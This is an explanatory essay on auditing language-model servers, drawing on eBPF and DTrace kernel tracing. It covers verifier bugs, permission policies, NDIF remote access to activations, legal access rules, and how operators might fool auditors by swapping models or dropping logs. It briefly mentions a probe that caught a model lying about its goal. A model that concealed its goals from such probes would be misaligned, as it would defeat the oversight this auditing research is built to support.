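Before Linux runs an eBPF program, the kernel's verifier examines the paths the program could take and tracks the range of values each variable could hold. *Keel* (2026) explains that this method is imprecise because it does not track how variables relate to one another. Suppose *x* lies between 0 and 10 and *y* is a copy of *x*. Then *x* − *y* is always 0, but a checker that tracks only the two ranges must allow for any value from −10 to 10. It would reject a safe program that used *x* − *y* as a position in a short table.

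A verifier that rejects a safe program wastes a developer's time, but one that accepts an unsafe program can expose the whole machine. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 security-related bugs found in Linux's change history for 2021 and 2022, 22 in the verifier and 18 in helper functions. Helpers are ordinary kernel functions that eBPF programs may call, and the verifier does not examine their code. Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, and about half of them called at least 30 other kernel functions.

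The researchers wrote a program that passed the verifier and then crashed the kernel, because it gave a helper an argument containing an invalid address, which the verifier did not check. Another program ran for 800 seconds by nesting a helper that repeats an action. They calculated that with more nesting it could run for millions of years. DTrace avoids both dangers by allowing no loops and calling no other part of the kernel, but these limits make D a much less capable language.

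Later work found most eBPF vulnerabilities outside the verifier. In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) collected 2,766 vulnerabilities, mostly from the kernel's record of fixes. About two thirds were in the code that supports eBPF programs while they run, 520 were in the verifier, and 222 were in the compiler that turns checked programs into machine code. These figures count what developers fixed, not how often attackers succeeded.

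An auditor's own tool can also leak data. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to rewrite eBPF programs in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system found and fixed nine bugs in existing programs that the verifier had accepted. One tool copied about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory to an ordinary program along with each file name it reported. The extra data revealed the kernel's location in memory, which Linux randomises to hinder attackers. The leak was accidental, and the file names could still have been correct.

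Under one proposed improvement, the person loading a program supplies a proof of safety where the verifier's own reasoning is too imprecise, and the kernel only has to check that proof. But *Keel* reports 13 previously unknown bugs in the proof checker and shows that an attacker could use them to forge a proof for an unsafe program. It replaces the checker with one proved correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

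### Finer permissions for eBPF

Even a perfect verifier would not determine who may observe whom. Linux has separate permissions for loading eBPF programs and attaching them to measurement points, but *KrakenGuard* (Patel, Buhl-Nielsen et al., 2026) still calls Linux's access control close to "all-or-nothing". A process with both permissions can read the memory of every other process. Solaris uses `dtrace_user` to limit such access to one customer's processes, but Linux can't impose this limit.

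Such a process can also interfere with what it observes. In one known attack, an eBPF program attaches to the `read` system call. When the software that manages a cluster's containers reads its instructions, the program replaces them with others that give the attacker much wider powers. The verifier accepts the program because it uses only permitted helpers.

A process with enough permissions can also alter any eBPF map on the machine, including those where other tools keep their counts. An auditor's totals could therefore be wrong without any error message.

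In KrakenGuard, a manager holds the permissions needed to load eBPF programs. Other users send it their programs, and it loads only those that comply with a written policy. It checks each program with symbolic execution, which treats the input as unknown and follows every path that some input could trigger. A policy can list the helpers a program may call, the maps it may read or write, and the parts of its input it may touch. One example policy lets a program read the first part of a network packet and change a few bytes of it, but only if the packet is addressed to port 80, which web servers use.

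Policies can also depend on what a program has already done. In an example from Patel and colleagues, a program that has read a map containing secrets may not then send a packet. A similar rule would suit an auditor's probe on a model server, which could be allowed to read a user's activations but return only a count.

KrakenGuard stopped the attack on the container software because its policy left out the two helpers the attack needed. It also caught three attacks that had exploited bugs in the verifier, each in about 0.2 seconds. Most of the ordinary programs tested took less than a second to check, and the slowest took 28 seconds. Checking whether two programs would interfere with each other took up to 63 seconds. In one case the analysis did not finish within a few minutes, and KrakenGuard refuses programs that exceed its time limit.

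For an auditor, a more serious limitation is that KrakenGuard does not support helpers that directly read kernel memory outside a program's maps and input. Network filters seldom need these helpers, but tracing tools often use them to follow pointers from one kernel structure to another. KrakenGuard also relies on handwritten helper models that developers may have to revise for each kernel version.

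### One request to a shared model

A similar arrangement already exists for open language models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), developed at Northeastern University, keeps large models loaded on shared GPUs. Researchers use the NNsight library to describe what they want to read or change, and NDIF runs the experiment for them. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, illustrate it with a small experiment on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

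1. The researcher writes a few lines of Python. They give the model the text "The truth is the", set three numbers inside layer 16 to 10 at the last token, and ask for the output.
2. NNsight does not run these lines immediately. It records them as an intervention graph, a list of operations and the connections between them, and can check on the researcher's computer that the sizes of the data match.
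3. The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF, along with a key that identifies the researcher.
4. NDIF accepts only operations on its list of permitted ones. It joins the graph to the model's own computation through getters, which copy values out of the model, and setters, which put values in.
5. The server runs the model and returns only what the researcher marked for saving. With the three numbers changed, the model's next word is "lie".

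A graph may not contain a cycle. For example, it cannot use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same pass, because that value already depends on layer 10.

Several researchers can share one copy of a model because none of them has direct access to its weights. A researcher can simulate a change to a weight by altering activations, which leaves the model unchanged for everyone else. Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, instead lets researchers run any code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this unsafe on a shared model, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy.

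NDIF's list of permitted operations has the same role as eBPF's list of helpers and could have the same weakness. NNsight supports 217 basic PyTorch operations, and a bug in any that NDIF permits might let one researcher affect another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mainly evaluate speed, but a company with secret weights would also want to see how well the service withstands deliberate attack.

NDIF currently hosts some large models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, the smaller gpt-oss model, the older GPT-J and an image generator, and offers to load other open models on request. *Get Started* adds DeepSeek-R1 models. The service is free for research and education, but *The Fabric* says users need a US affiliation or collaborator. *eDIF* (2025) reports on a European pilot of the same design, in which every participant wanted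 continued access despite occasional freezes and limited bandwidth.

All these models have public weights, so an auditor with enough GPUs could inspect them without NDIF. The service spares auditors the cost of those GPUs, but an auditor of a closed model lacks permission to inspect it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no access to models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but argue that the companies behind them could adopt the same design without releasing weights.

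### Permission to read and permission to write

In the example above, changing three numbers made the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". In a live service, such a change would alter what a user reads, and the auditor's records would describe an answer that the auditor had helped to produce. Changing activations could also weaken a model's refusals. Permission to read activations should therefore not include permission to change them.

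Ordinary PyTorch hooks do not separate examining a computation from modifying it. NNsight's graphs make this easier, since a server could reject every graph that contains a setter. NDIF chooses to let its users both examine and modify every step of the computation. This is reasonable for experiments on open models, where the altered answer goes only to the researcher who altered it.

Auditors do sometimes need to write, for instance to suppress a feature and see whether the answer changes. They can run such a test on a replayed conversation, whose new answer reaches no user. DTrace's privileges suggest a set of levels for a model server:

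| Permission | Closest case in DTrace | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| read activations for the auditor's own prompts | `dtrace_proc` | revealing the developer's secrets |
| read activations for users' requests | `dtrace_kernel` | revealing private conversations as well |
| change activations in a replay | stopping one's own process | obtaining answers the model would normally refuse |
| change activations in the live service | crashing the kernel | altering users' answers |

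An auditor who wants to measure how often a model was deceptive last week needs the second permission, and perhaps the third to check the result. Few audits, if any, seem to need the fourth.

### What the rules give an auditor

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes monitoring after release mainly the provider's job. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. It gives outside auditors no right to that data and does not mention activations.

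Article 92 gives the European Commission stronger powers over general-purpose models, the category that includes most large language models. The Commission can evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for example when the provider's documents do not establish whether it complies with the Act. It can request access to the model through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code. The article does not mention activations, but a service like NDIF would seem to qualify as a technical means. The experts would learn much less from a language model's source code alone than from a kernel's, because the model's behaviour depends on its weights. A customer's auditor cannot invoke these powers, which belong to the Commission.

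In the United States, the White House accord of September 2026 provides for external auditors, but it is voluntary. A promise to hire an auditor does not by itself give the auditor the right to read activations, so the auditor's contract would have to grant it. The contract should also specify who may change activations, how long the company must keep the logs and old weights needed for replay, and whether the company must announce changes to the model.

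### The dispute over deeper access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an auditor who can only send prompts and read answers cannot examine a model rigorously. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite that work, along with a 2023 proposal by Bucknall and Trager for research interfaces that reveal more than commercial ones do. Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* goes further and proposes letting outsiders inspect a model while the developer keeps custody of it. It argues that closed models concentrate knowledge in a few companies and that open ones leave nobody accountable for harm.

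Later results support a narrower case for access to activations. The most useful tool in AuditBench did not need them, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that interpretability tools did not improve on predictions made from the conversation alone. The best argument for access is that activations can reveal what a model conceals. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught most of a model's lies about its goal when the text gave no clue.

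Developers have reasons to be cautious. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues accept that a company may want to keep its weights secret for business or safety reasons, and warn that greater transparency could help people exploit a model's weaknesses. Keeping the file of weights on the server does not remove the first concern, because activations can give weights away. Suppose one number in a layer's output is

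$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

and an auditor can read both the inputs and the output. If inputs of 1 and 2 give 8, and inputs of 2 and 1 give 7, the weights must be 2 and 3. A multiplication with 4,096 inputs needs 4,096 sufficiently different readings, and each token supplies one. An auditor who could read both sides of the multiplication could therefore calculate all its weights, apart from rounding, from a few thousand tokens of text.

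A developer can make this much harder by offering only the residual stream, where each layer's contribution combines many steps, or only the scores from a probe. If it offers only scores, it would also have to limit the number of probes, because an auditor could reconstruct an activation with 4,096 entries from the scores of 4,096 independent linear probes.

Privacy is a separate problem. Li and colleagues recovered much of a model's input text from its activations, so removing the text from an auditor's data does not make the data anonymous. For most counts, the activations do not need to leave the server. The server could run the auditor's probe and return the number of flags, and release individual conversations only when the auditor has to check whether the flags are right.

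### Whether the auditor probed the right model

An operator could give an auditor full access to a model that users never receive. For example, it might run the original model for the auditor and a cheaper version with 4-bit weights for users. A probe tested on the original could then have a different error rate in the live service.

An auditor can check whether the operator has substituted a different model by sending prompts from an ordinary customer account and recording the answers. The operator then runs the prompts and answers through the declared model, and the auditor checks the probability that model assigns to each token in the answers. Answers from a different model would be less probable under the declared one. The check must allow for small rounding differences and, if the model has a router, for the selection of different experts.

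The activation fingerprints in *DiFR* give a more sensitive test, though subtle changes take many more tokens to detect than 4-bit weights do. The live server has to save its fingerprints before the operator learns which requests the auditor will check. Otherwise the operator could run the declared model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

Both tests also depend on who performs the comparison. An operator that runs the replay and reports the result could invent a match, so the auditor would need to run the declared weights independently, perhaps at a secure site, or obtain evidence from the hardware.

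Some processors and GPUs can supply such evidence through remote attestation. When the server starts, a protected part of the chip computes a fingerprint of the software, and that software computes another of the weights it loads. The auditor sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor then checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. Because the random number is new each time, the operator cannot reuse an earlier signed statement.

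The signature shows which software and weights the machine loaded, provided that the chip is secure and the auditor has examined the software behind the fingerprint. The operator could still send some customers' requests to a different machine, so the auditor also needs to send prompts from ordinary accounts, and the operator must not be able to recognise those prompts.

### Whether the records are complete

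Cantrill and colleagues designed DTrace to report whenever it fails to record data, but an administrator could still delete lines from the output to mislead an auditor.

A model server can make later deletions detectable by numbering its records and storing in each one a fingerprint of the record before it. If the operator sends the auditor the latest fingerprint every hour, the operator cannot remove or alter an older record without causing a mismatch between fingerprints. This method does not reveal requests that the server never recorded.

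To find missing requests, the auditor can use the prompts sent from ordinary accounts a second time and look for them in the log. If the operator leaves out a share *p* of all requests at random, the probability that at least one of the auditor's *k* requests is missing is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If 1 percent of requests are missing from the log at random, an auditor who sends 300 test prompts has a 95 percent chance that at least one of them will be missing. The server may simply have dropped records because it was busy, but in that case the share of the auditor's prompts that are missing should roughly match the share of records the server reports dropping.

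The test is much weaker when the operator omits requests selectively. If the operator hides 100 harmful requests among 10 million, a random prompt has only a one in 100,000 chance of being left out in the same way, and 300 prompts would reveal the gap 0.3 percent of the time. Prompts that resemble the harmful requests would be more likely to be left out. The auditor can also compare the log with a count that the company keeps for another purpose, such as the number of tokens it billed to customers. Even 100 missing requests would make the two totals differ, as long as the company billed for them and both systems counted tokens in the same way.
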